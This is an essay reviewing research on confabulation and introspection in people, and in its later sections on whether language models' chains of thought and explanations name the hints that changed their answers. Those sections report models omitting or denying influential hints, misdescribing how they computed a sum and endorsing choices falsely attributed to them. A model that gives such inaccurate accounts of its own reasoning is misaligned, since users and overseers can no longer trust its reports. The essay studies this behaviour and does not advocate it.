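Bortolotti thinks that people who do not know why they chose something usually don't say so because they are unaware that they don't know. The true cause can be unavailable to them in several ways. A shopper may never have heard that position affects choices. The director may have learned about bias on a training course but be unwilling to believe that she is biased herself. Others know about a possible cause but dismiss it as too implausible. The shoppers seem to have done this after the interviewer mentioned position, since they rejected the correct explanation.

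Bortolotti sees two problems with confabulation. First, the person's explanation isn't based on anything relevant to how they made the choice, even if it happens to be true. Second, the person may adopt further beliefs that fit the explanation, as Roberto does about the brightness of the stockings and the director does about Arya's confidence.

More unusually, Bortolotti argues that confabulation also has benefits, including some that help people gain knowledge. Henry, a patient with a damaged memory, says he has been married for four months, although it is really 30 years. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted. His story is false, but it lets him make sense of the fragments he remembers and keep talking to other people, who may correct him.

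She thinks that healthy people benefit in a similar way. People who give reasons for their choices can see themselves as competent, as acting for reasons and as having fairly stable preferences, and people who see themselves this way tend to persist with their goals and solve problems better. An explanation also gives others something to discuss. If Roberto tells a friend that his stockings are the brightest, the friend can hold all four pairs up to the light, whereas the conversation may end if he says he chose at random.

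The second argument seems more persuasive than the first. The research Bortolotti cites is about people who think well of themselves or believe in their own abilities, and she extends it to people who confabulate. For instance, she mentions a finding that graduates who played down the inconsistency of their preferences felt better about their job search and were more likely to get desirable offers. But playing down inconsistency differs from giving a false cause for a choice, and confident graduates may do better at interviews for other reasons. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare people who made up an explanation with similar people who admitted they had none.

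Bortolotti concedes that "I don't know" can start a conversation just as well if the listener takes it to mean that there is still an answer to find. She also suggests that people may come to live up to the reasons they give. The director who claims to value experience, for example, may pay more attention to it next time, which would benefit the next applicant. But people can also live up to reasons that do not suit them, as some of the students who chose posters may have done.

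In the end, she thinks schools could teach children about hidden influences on their choices, if this turned out to reduce confabulation. But she thinks teachers should also consider what besides confabulation could give people the sense of acting for reasons. They could, for example, teach children ways to counteract these influences, so that more of their choices follow from their reasons.

### What introspection is supposed to reach

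Besides what the shoppers thought the interviewer wanted, there is the question of what researchers should expect introspection to reveal. Many writers have taken the stocking study as evidence that people cannot trust introspection about how they make decisions. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, attributes this conclusion to two fallacies. The first, "equivocal targets", is expecting introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a mental process, when its proper target is the process itself. The second, "equivocal mechanisms", is confusing introspection about a decision with other activities, such as reasoning and retrospection.

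The shopper in the earlier example compares each pair of stockings with the last one and so comes to prefer the pair on the right. On this view, she is introspecting when she is aware of comparing them and of her growing preference. The position of the stockings influenced the process but was not part of what went on in her mind, so she could be aware of everything that was and still miss it. When the interviewer asks why she chose that pair, she has to remember what happened and work out what probably mattered. A wrong answer may then come from poor memory or poor reasoning, neither of which is a failure of introspection.

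The point about mechanisms is a good one, because Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people answer such questions by applying causal theories. If so, the shoppers' mistakes show how well those theories work, but are little evidence of how accurate introspection would have been if anybody had used it. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people fall back on theories because they have nothing better. But the stocking study can't distinguish people who were unable to introspect on their decision from people who didn't try.

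The point about targets is less damaging to the 1977 paper. In their abstract, Nisbett and Wilson describe the processes as those "mediating the effects of a stimulus on a response". A shopper who was aware of every comparison she made, but not of how position had affected them, would lack the knowledge that they said people lack. The article can reasonably use "introspection" in a narrower sense, and critics had complained since 1978 that nobody had defined a mental process. But a market researcher who asks why people buy stockings wants to know the causes, however "introspection" is defined.

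The stocking study also doesn't support introspection in the narrower sense. Nobody recorded what the shoppers were aware of while they chose, so we don't know whether they could have described it correctly.

### Reading one's own mind

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they think and feel, and doubted only that they can observe the processes that produce those thoughts and feelings. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people have no direct access even to their own judgments and decisions. In his view, they work these out through mindreading, the same faculty they use to work out what other people think.

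The mindreading faculty has to work from evidence. When you try to tell what a friend is thinking, you use what you can see and hear of her behaviour and circumstances. When you try to tell what you yourself are thinking, you can also use your sensations, your mental images and the words that run through your head. Carruthers accepts that people can introspect on all three. But judgments and decisions are not among them, so he thinks that people can know their own judgments and decisions only by interpreting the evidence.

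Suppose the words "I'll have the soup" go through Clara's mind as she reads the menu. She can know directly that she thought those words. But the words could express a decision, or she could be trying out the idea or rehearsing what to say to the waiter. On Carruthers's view, she takes them as a decision because that makes sense in the circumstances, much as the waiter would if she said them aloud. She does this so quickly and unconsciously that it seems to her that she simply knows what she has decided, so Carruthers gives no weight to the common belief that people can observe their own decisions.

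Carruthers's theory predicts that people who are bad at understanding others should also be bad at knowing their own attitudes, because a single faculty does both. He therefore has to answer claims that some people with schizophrenia can read other minds but not their own, and that some people with autism can do the reverse. Some people in Hurlburt's beeper studies also reported having a definite thought without any words or images. If they observed such a thought directly, his theory is wrong, so he has to treat their reports as interpretations too.

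The most relevant prediction here is that people should make the same kinds of mistakes about themselves as about others whenever the evidence misleads them. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011), an essay defending the same view, says that experiments have found these parallel errors.

The stocking study is weaker evidence for this than it may look. Bortolotti points out that the shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen and sincerely endorsed their choice. They did not know what had caused it, but she thinks it is far too demanding to say that people know their own attitudes only if they also know where these came from.

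One of her three shoppers makes the sort of mistake Carruthers needs. When Roberto says he chose the pair because it was the brightest, he implies that he had judged it the brightest before he chose it, but he had not. He is therefore wrong about his own earlier judgment as well as about its effect. Sylvia did make that judgment, and Swati does not claim to have made it. So the study supports Carruthers only to the extent that the shoppers were like Roberto, which nobody has shown. The split-brain patient who stood up on command and said he needed to stretch is a better example, because he credited himself with a motive he almost certainly did not have.

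Even clear examples do not show what people do the rest of the time. The National Humanities Center essay acknowledges that philosophers such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but hold that at other times they know their thoughts by introspection. *Confabulation does not undermine introspection for propositional attitudes* (2019) also rejects Carruthers's inference from these errors to his general conclusion. ("Propositional attitudes" are states such as judging, wanting and deciding.) Nisbett and Wilson faced the same difficulty when they used people's wrong explanations to draw conclusions about their correct ones.

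Carruthers's argument against two methods relies on the claim that people cannot tell confabulation from what they take to be introspection. Fiala and Nichols deny this in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, saying that people are typically unsure when they confabulate but confident in the cases that defenders of introspection have in mind.

The experiments do not clearly favour either side. The typical answer in the shock experiment, about building radios, sounds like the hesitant guess that Fiala and Nichols describe. But people in the choice-blindness research explained switched choices about as confidently as real ones. The shoppers and the students who rated the teacher also seemed very sure, though mainly when denying an influence.

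Even a clear difference in confidence would not refute Carruthers. We are surer that a friend is angry when she shouts than when she goes quiet, although we are interpreting her behaviour both times. Clara may likewise be surer of some of her own decisions because she has better evidence for them.

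## Comparing stated weights with each person's choices

If Clara makes the same kind of decision many times, a researcher can check her explanation against her choices rather than rely on how sure she sounds. Suppose she chooses between dozens of pairs of flats and then says that size mattered about twice as much to her as the kitchen. The researcher can estimate how much each one counted from how often she gave up a better kitchen for more space. An attribute weight is how much one feature of the options counts in a person's choices, as stated by the person or estimated by a researcher.

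### Stockbrokers and clinicians

Psychologists tried this early on with experts. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors in Standard & Poor's reports, and worked out how each had used them. For both brokers, the effect of one factor often depended on another. A broker might care about rising sales only if the company has little debt, for example. Slovic thought the technique could give experts insight into their own thinking, so he presumably thought their insight was incomplete.

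Other researchers used regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce a person's judgments. A clinical psychologist might read 100 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and judge how ill each patient is. The researcher uses regression to estimate a weight for each score, then compares it with the weight the psychologist says he gave that score. In their 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported serious discrepancies between the estimated and stated weights.

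The studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to rules the experts had learned in training. They expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to be fairly accurate for the same reason. As one check, they proposed asking experts for their weights before they saw any cases.

The discrepancies are open to doubt too. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that research on choice in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody chooses by adding up weighted features, although people often take shortcuts. Someone who correctly described a shortcut might have seemed to lack insight only because the researcher had fitted the wrong model.

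### Working out weights from choices

Suppose homes differ only in size and kitchen quality, each scored from 0 to 1, and Clara picks one home from each pair. She isn't perfectly consistent, so the researcher models how likely she is to pick home A:

probability of picking A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−D))

D = *s* × (A's lead in size) + *k* × (A's lead in kitchen quality)

The researcher wants to find the weights *s* and *k*. If the homes are equally good, D is 0 and Clara picks A half the time. The further D rises above 0, the more likely she is to pick A.

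If Clara picks A 88 per cent of the time when A is larger by 0.5 and the kitchens are equally good, D must be about 2, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88, so *s* = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If she also picks A 73 per cent of the time when A's kitchen is better by 0.5 and the sizes are equal, D is about 1 and *k* is about 2, so size counted twice as much as the kitchen. Only the ratio of *s* to *k* means much here, because someone who cares more about both features makes the same choices as someone who chooses more consistently.

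Clara's choices can also reveal a shortcut. The table shows how often she would pick A under each of four rules if the homes were otherwise equal.

| Clara's rule | A larger by 0.5 | A larger by 0.1 | A's kitchen better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size counts twice as much as the kitchen | 88% | 60% | 73% |
| Only size counts | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| Size and kitchen count equally | 88% | 60% | 88% |
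| She notes only which home is better on each feature, with size counting twice as much | 88% | 88% | 73% |

Someone who considers only which of two homes is larger will choose the larger one as often when the difference is small as when it is big. With enough choices, a researcher can distinguish this person from someone who considers how much larger it is. Real homes differ in many ways, so a computer has to search for the combination of rule and weights that best fits a person's choices.

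### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues used models like these in five studies of 1,144 American adults recruited online. In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Everyone in the first study saw the same pairs, but each person in the second saw a different set, to check that the results did not depend on the particular homes.

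In the third study, participants chose between real films that differed in things like plot, dialogue and cinematography. They later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose carefully.

Participants had to wait seven seconds before making each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

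Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones they had cared about, and named the one they had used most. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each matched what they had done. The shortcuts were relying on one feature, giving equal weight to every feature they considered, and noting only which option was better on each feature. A person can combine the last shortcut with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including the full method with no shortcuts.

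Morris and colleagues checked their analysis on simulated people whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. Only 40 per cent of the real participants used the full method, which supports the complaint about the older research.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
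|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one feature | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Participants who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The researchers calculated each person's correlation across the nine features and then averaged the correlations. This kept people's opposite tastes from cancelling out, which could happen when Nisbett and Bellows averaged judgments of a job applicant.

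About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, compared with 15 per cent in the film study. Someone who chooses only by size needs to report only that to get a correlation close to 1. But the other participants were nearly as accurate, as the table shows. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most important features, the average correlations were still .71, .80 and .42, so people knew more than just which features they had ignored.

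Morris and colleagues also stress that stated and fitted weights differed by an average of only 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a person can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about what drove their choices. If Clara chose only by size but claimed that none of the nine features mattered, her error would be 1 for size and 0 for the other eight, an average of 0.11.

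One step in the analysis may also make the participants look more accurate than they were. The researchers combined the three kinds of answer about weights, apparently giving most influence to the kind that best fitted the method suggested by a person's choices. Suppose Clara chose only by size and named size as the feature she had used most, but also rated herself as caring a good deal about kitchens and traffic. Her weights would look almost perfectly accurate, though two of the influences she claimed had no effect on her choices. Morris and colleagues report that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results, so this step probably doesn't explain much of the accuracy.

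A mistake like Clara's would also show up in answers about method, which were much less accurate. Nearly two-thirds of participants in the home studies and just over half in the film study named the wrong method. They still did better than the chance rate of one in six, but that rate is easy to beat because some methods were much more common than others. If half of the participants relied on one feature, someone who always guessed the more common version of that method would be right at least a quarter of the time.

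The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists, from graduate students to faculty, to predict the results of the home studies. On average, they predicted a correlation of .44 between stated and fitted weights. The highest prediction was .80, made by only three people. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting .32 on average. But as a group, the experts expected 36 per cent of participants to name the right method, which was almost exactly correct. They may not have expected so many people to choose by one feature, but their predicted correlation was also far too low for participants who used several. Many people in the field had evidently underestimated how well people can report their weights, whatever the reports are based on.

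### Paying observers to guess

To test whether participants needed introspection to describe their choices, Morris and colleagues ran two more studies in which they paired each observer with someone who had taken part in the first home study or the film study. The observer saw the same pairs of options, learned after seven seconds which one the other person had chosen, and clicked on it. At the end, observers answered the same questions as the original participants, but about the other person. The researchers paid observers more for more accurate answers, which they had not done for the original participants.

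The observers' average correlations were .17 lower for homes and .25 lower for films, or about .63 and .32. Their accuracy about homes is not surprising, since it is easy to see what matters to someone who nearly always picks the larger home. Both groups were less accurate about films, but the people who had made the choices had a larger advantage there. This may be because fewer of them relied on a single feature, which would have made a pattern harder for an observer to see.

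The people who had made the choices were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name the right method, which means that roughly 26 to 28 per cent of observers were right about homes, and 35 to 38 per cent about films. That is well above one in six, even though observers could not have introspected on somebody else's choices. The evidence of an advantage is weaker for method than for weights. Several of the differences were only just statistically significant, and the difference on one measure in the film study was not significant.

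Nisbett and Wilson could have explained much of the accuracy, since the tables showed participants the likely causes, and anyone would accept size or traffic as a reason for choosing a home. But they also expected people's reports to be most accurate when few other causes seem plausible. A person who chose by size alone had eight other plausible reasons on the screen, so the 1977 account implies that she would tend to credit some of them too.

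The choosers' advantage over observers is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain. If both groups had relied only on shared ideas about why people rent homes, they should have done equally well. The observers also had the other person's choices to learn from, and more to gain from answering correctly. But a stranger may find it dull to watch somebody else choose 100 homes, and money may not fully make up for that.

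The experiments did not test whether people notice the influence of position, which the shoppers in the stocking study denied. The questions about weights covered only the nine listed features. Morris and colleagues also excluded anyone who had picked the option on the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who click without reading, but it also removes anyone with a strong habit of choosing by position. A participant could therefore have described her weights perfectly without noticing that an option's place on the screen had swayed her.

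Morris and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the people they had recruited to make choices, including those who misunderstood the questions or admitted paying little attention, so the averages describe fairly careful participants. They also accept that few real choices come in tables, and that people may find it harder to recognise an influence that nobody has listed for them. They add that the results may not apply to decisions such as choosing between job candidates, because people may be reluctant to notice or admit social biases.

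The models also simplify by assuming that a person keeps the same weights and method for all 100 choices, and that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on another, although it did for Slovic's stockbrokers. The researchers found no sign that participants strongly violated these assumptions. They argue that any errors in the models add noise, so people are probably more accurate than the figures suggest. That would be true of random errors, but a systematic error could make the figures too high or too low.

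### What only the chooser knows

Morris and colleagues think people probably did better than the observers by introspecting, but they accept that their experiments do not prove it. Someone choosing a home may know things about herself that a stranger doesn't, such as that she hates small rooms or once lived beside a noisy road. She could use that knowledge to report her weights accurately without having observed how she made the 100 choices. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed that such private knowledge could give people an advantage over observers.

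The researchers give three reasons for doubting that past experience explains their results. First, if people were relying on past experience, those who had chosen more homes or films in their lives should have been more accurate, but they were not. Second, people with similar backgrounds might have similar ideas about what they like, so observers should have been more accurate when they resembled the person they were watching in characteristics such as age and race. But such similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in observers' accuracy. Third, choosing from a table of nine features is so unlike ordinary house-hunting that memories of past choices might be little help.

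The third reason seems the strongest, though it matters less if people know what they like in general and not just what they chose before. A person can know that she hates traffic without having rented ten flats. Two people of the same age and race may disagree completely about kitchens, so an observer who shares someone's background still has a poor guide to that person's tastes.

Nisbett and Wilson's proposal for experts would provide a better test. Researchers could ask people how much each feature matters to them before they see any homes, whereas Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. If the advance answers matched the fitted weights as closely as the later ones, we would not need to suppose that people had observed themselves choosing. Researchers could also show observers the advance answers along with the choices, and test whether the observers then estimated the weights as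 accurately as the choosers did.

Clara might also remember what she was thinking as she chose. If she kept thinking "too much traffic", she could conclude that traffic had counted heavily. An observer who saw only her choices would not have this evidence. Critics had asked in 1978 whether such thoughts are part of the process or only content, and a correlation between stated and fitted weights can't answer that question.

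Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would make private knowledge a less likely explanation for accurate reports. It would use subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh the features of options in ways they would find hard to predict. Participants who correctly reported such a change could hardly have worked it out from what they already knew about their tastes. The experiment would also be closer to those of 1977, because people don't normally give a visual cue, or an item's place on a table, as a reason for their choice.

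### Whether training could help

Participants' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because a correlation calculated from only nine features is imprecise. People's choice of method, their understanding of the questions and the fit of the model together explained no more than about a quarter of the variation. A test of reasoning, a test of attention and questionnaires about how much people reflect on themselves did not reliably predict accuracy. People who thought they had good insight into themselves were therefore not noticeably better at describing their choices.

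One possible explanation is that some people were paying more attention to their own thinking. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, cites a well-known experiment in which people who are busy with another task fail to see a gorilla walk through the scene, though they could easily have seen it if they had been attending to it. He suggests that people miss some steps in their own judgments for the same reason, and could learn to notice them. He doubts that anyone could become aware of some other steps, such as the calculations behind seeing depth. But someone judging how common murder is might notice that she is going by how easily examples come to mind.

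If Morris is right, the 1977 experiments may show only what untrained people fail to notice. He compares drawing a broader conclusion from them to deciding that nobody can understand calculus because eight-year-olds can't.

His evidence is mostly indirect, as he acknowledges. Many cognitive therapists and meditation teachers believe people can learn to notice thoughts they used to miss, and their clients often say they have learned to. But people may feel they understand themselves better without being any more accurate.

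Morris also cites experiments on implicit attitudes, the quick positive or negative reactions that psychologists measure with timed sorting tests. People who are told what these attitudes are and asked to attend to their reactions can predict their test results fairly accurately. In another experiment, people judged their own performance on a visual task and received feedback on how well they had judged it. Their judgments became more accurate, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. In both cases, though, people may have become better at inferring the right answer without gaining new access to their thinking.

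Morris therefore proposes to test training with choices like those between homes. Researchers could teach some people to attend to their thoughts, for example in a meditation course, then see whether their stated weights match their fitted weights better than untrained people's do. A meditation course doesn't teach people how much they care about a car's fuel consumption, so if it made them more accurate about such weights, better theories of choice would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers should also train observers. If training helped people describe their own choices more than it helped observers describe someone else's, that would be further evidence of introspection.

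Telling people to watch themselves may not be enough. The instruction made no significant difference in MacCoun's experiment, though his groups were small. Morris and colleagues gave it to everyone, so their studies can't show whether it helped. Morris expects people to find this kind of attention difficult, because the steps in a judgment pass quickly and people must also attend to the task. They also tend to start explaining themselves when they mean to observe.

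This makes the idea hard to refute, because he could blame any failure on poor training. He suggests developing a separate measure of how well people attend to their own thoughts. If training improved attention on that measure but not the accuracy of people's reports, the result would count against the idea.

Training might also change how people choose. A person who watches herself closely may settle on a simpler rule that is easier to report, such as always taking the larger home. Her stated weights would then match her choices better even if she had become no better at introspection. Morris thinks that people would mostly change a process only after becoming aware of it, but a series of 100 choices leaves plenty of time to do both. Researchers could check by comparing how trained and untrained people choose, and then comparing how accurately they report their weights when they use the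 same method.

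## Do language models name what changed their answers?

A hundred choices can show how much Clara cares about size, but not what decided any one of them. To find that out, a researcher would have to make her forget a choice, then show her the same two homes again with one feature changed. That is impossible with a person, but it is easy with a language model, which has no memory of an earlier conversation unless someone supplies it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from a vast amount of text to write replies roughly one word at a time.

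Several research groups have therefore tested models with a design similar to the 1977 one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model answers A without the hint and C with it, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. A faithful explanation names the factors that changed the model's answer.

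In the café, nobody could tell which of the soup orders the photograph had caused. With a model, researchers can pick out the answers that changed and check only those. Most studies report a rate:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation names the hint ÷ changed answers

Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio, this rate counts the same answers above and below the line, so it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

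The method still has weaknesses. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so an answer can change between runs by chance. The rate also leaves out the opposite mistake, crediting something that had no effect, as readers did with the messy crib. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a definition that covers both mistakes by comparing whether an added factor changed the decision with whether the explanation mentions it.

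### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. A researcher can also let a model answer first and then ask how it reached the answer.

This resembles the difference between thinking aloud and explaining oneself afterwards, but a model also produces each word from all the text so far, including its own. If it has written "carry the 1", those words can affect the answer that follows. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have affected it.

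But a model also does a lot of computation to produce each word, and none of it appears in the text. A chain of thought can therefore leave out something that affected the answer. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. In a copy of the model, they replaced some parts with "features", units that often respond to something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features led to an answer, then tested some of these paths by suppressing or swapping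 features in the original model.

When this model adds 36 and 59, it runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses the stored fact that adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. But the same features as before had produced that answer.

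The reply is partly right, since the 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit. The model may also have been explaining why 95 is correct rather than how it got there, and like Swati with her stockings, it gave a good reason. But it wrote "I added" and "carried", which are claims about what it did, and the traced calculation contained no such steps.

Anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without knowing anything about the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this may be because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

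This example is a single sum, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The examples they published are the successes. But they do have direct evidence that the stored fact affects the model's answer. In one prompt, the model had to work out what year volume 36 of a journal appeared, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

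The steps a model writes before its answer are not always the ones it used, either. When another prompt required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

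### Hints that go unmentioned

Later hint experiments followed the approach of *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to reasoning tasks. For example, the positions of the answers to the sample questions might follow a pattern, or an expert might appear to favour one answer. These features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this counts against the simple idea that the question leads to reasoning, which alone determines the answer.

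Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to brevity. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for answers they could get by using a hint. The models came to use the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

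Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and set the models to choose the most probable word each time, which reduces chance differences between runs. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer picked at random. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the total for those hints. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint. In a second procedure, Young first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

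| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

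The two procedures' results differ most for the professor. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned him, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as relying on him. A model might write that the professor favours C and that it will check for itself, then argue for C. Similarly, the students in 1977 could remember the word pairs but did not give them as reasons. Young did not have people check a sample of the judgments, so we can't tell which procedure is more accurate.

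By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than the professor or their own supposed earlier answer, though by the second procedure they acknowledged the professor most often. People embarrassed about using a stolen key would probably mention it less often than the other hints. But Young's version of the stolen-key hint also included an instruction to use the information, which may have made the models more likely to mention it.

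Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not do clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's study but 39 per cent in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young thinks his hints were more explicit, his judge more lenient and the model perhaps updated. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used their own set of cues and found a rate of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but only 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the hints and the judge, and none is a general measure of how well a model explains itself. The gap between 59 and 7 per cent is more informative because Chua and Evans tested both models in the same way.

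Young's sixth hint, like the stocking study, involved position. He reordered the options so that the chosen wrong answer always came first. This changed only 186 of nearly 6,000 answers, about 3 per cent, so a denial that position had influenced the answer would usually have been correct.

He also searched the chains of thought and the final replies for words related to the hints. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their replies. That conclusion seems too strong, because he had asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply may leave out the professor because it leaves out almost everything. But the figures show that a user who sees only the reply can miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

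Models can also deny an influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then gave the answer the hint suggested. These statements are more like the shoppers' denials than a failure to mention the hint would be.

### Influences that nobody planted

A sentence that gives away the answer is an unusual influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for more ordinary influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They had a language model suggest factors that might affect the decisions. A program then tested which of these factors shifted another model's decisions without appearing as a justification in that model's chains of thought.

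They tested seven models and found such effects for gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which researchers had already identified by hand. They also found some that nobody had reported, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. An employer might have good reason to care about Spanish, but would not learn from the model's reasoning that it had affected the decision.

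This is much like sending a company identical CVs under different names, as one might do with the director who preferred Tim to Arya. It also shares a limitation with the 1977 studies. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for influences that models don't mention, so their results show that such influences exist, but not what share of all influences go unmentioned.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) adds nothing to the prompts and looks for contradictions. Suppose a model says yes when asked if one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. One contradiction could be a mistake. But if the model keeps switching to whatever argument supports yes, something other than the argument is probably producing the answer. Reasoning models did better than other models on such tests but still failed some.

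### Handing a model the wrong choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both people and models for choice blindness. The task was to pick the better of two AI-written replies. Fifty people did this online. On four trials each, they were shown the reply they had rejected on the next page and asked to justify choosing it. They detected 9 per cent of the switches.

Wu then gave 15 models pairs of this kind. After a model chose one reply and gave its reasons, he congratulated it on preferring the other and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their first preference had been weak.

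In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive". When falsely told that it had preferred this reply, it praised the same text as clear and relevant. However, it caught the other 99 false statements in that test.

The models had an advantage over people, because they could check a false statement against their first choice and reasons, which were still in the conversation. Wu therefore ran another version in which models gave their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still caught nearly all the false statements.

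Some models may also have gone along with the experimenter without losing track of their choice. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change them, they typically did so about 91 per cent of the time. The people in Tübingen who noticed a switch but still justified the wrong picture may have been doing something similar.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer to showing where such explanations come from. In a game about a secret choice, the researchers used random sampling to select an option and then added that option to the conversation. The model's later preference matched it about 99 per cent of the time, and the model produced a reason for whichever option had come up, although the conversation contained none. When the researchers instead wrote both a choice and a reason into the conversation beforehand, the model reported that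 reason.

### When a model has to write things down

A model can easily use the professor's suggested answer without writing about it, so leaving it out of the chain of thought may be weak evidence about harder reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that take some working out.

METR used mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and gave it clues to the answers. In one clue, an email contained a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and another email said to add 4 to the solution. The model had to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer was 15. Before the main test, METR checked whether each model could solve each clue without writing anything down.

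Some clues were too hard for a model to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

The answer depends on what counts as faithful. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that in a dream it saw 8 times 2, which is 16, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is faithful by METR's relaxed standard because the steps are there, even though the model misreports where it got them. By METR's strict standard, the model must acknowledge the clue, and models did not do this reliably even when the clues were complex. Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people could name what had influenced them, which is closer to the strict standard.

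METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, which they often ignored. Still, the chains of thought were useful for finding out what a model was doing, whatever it said about itself. Another model read them without seeing the clues and identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used one. It wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others.

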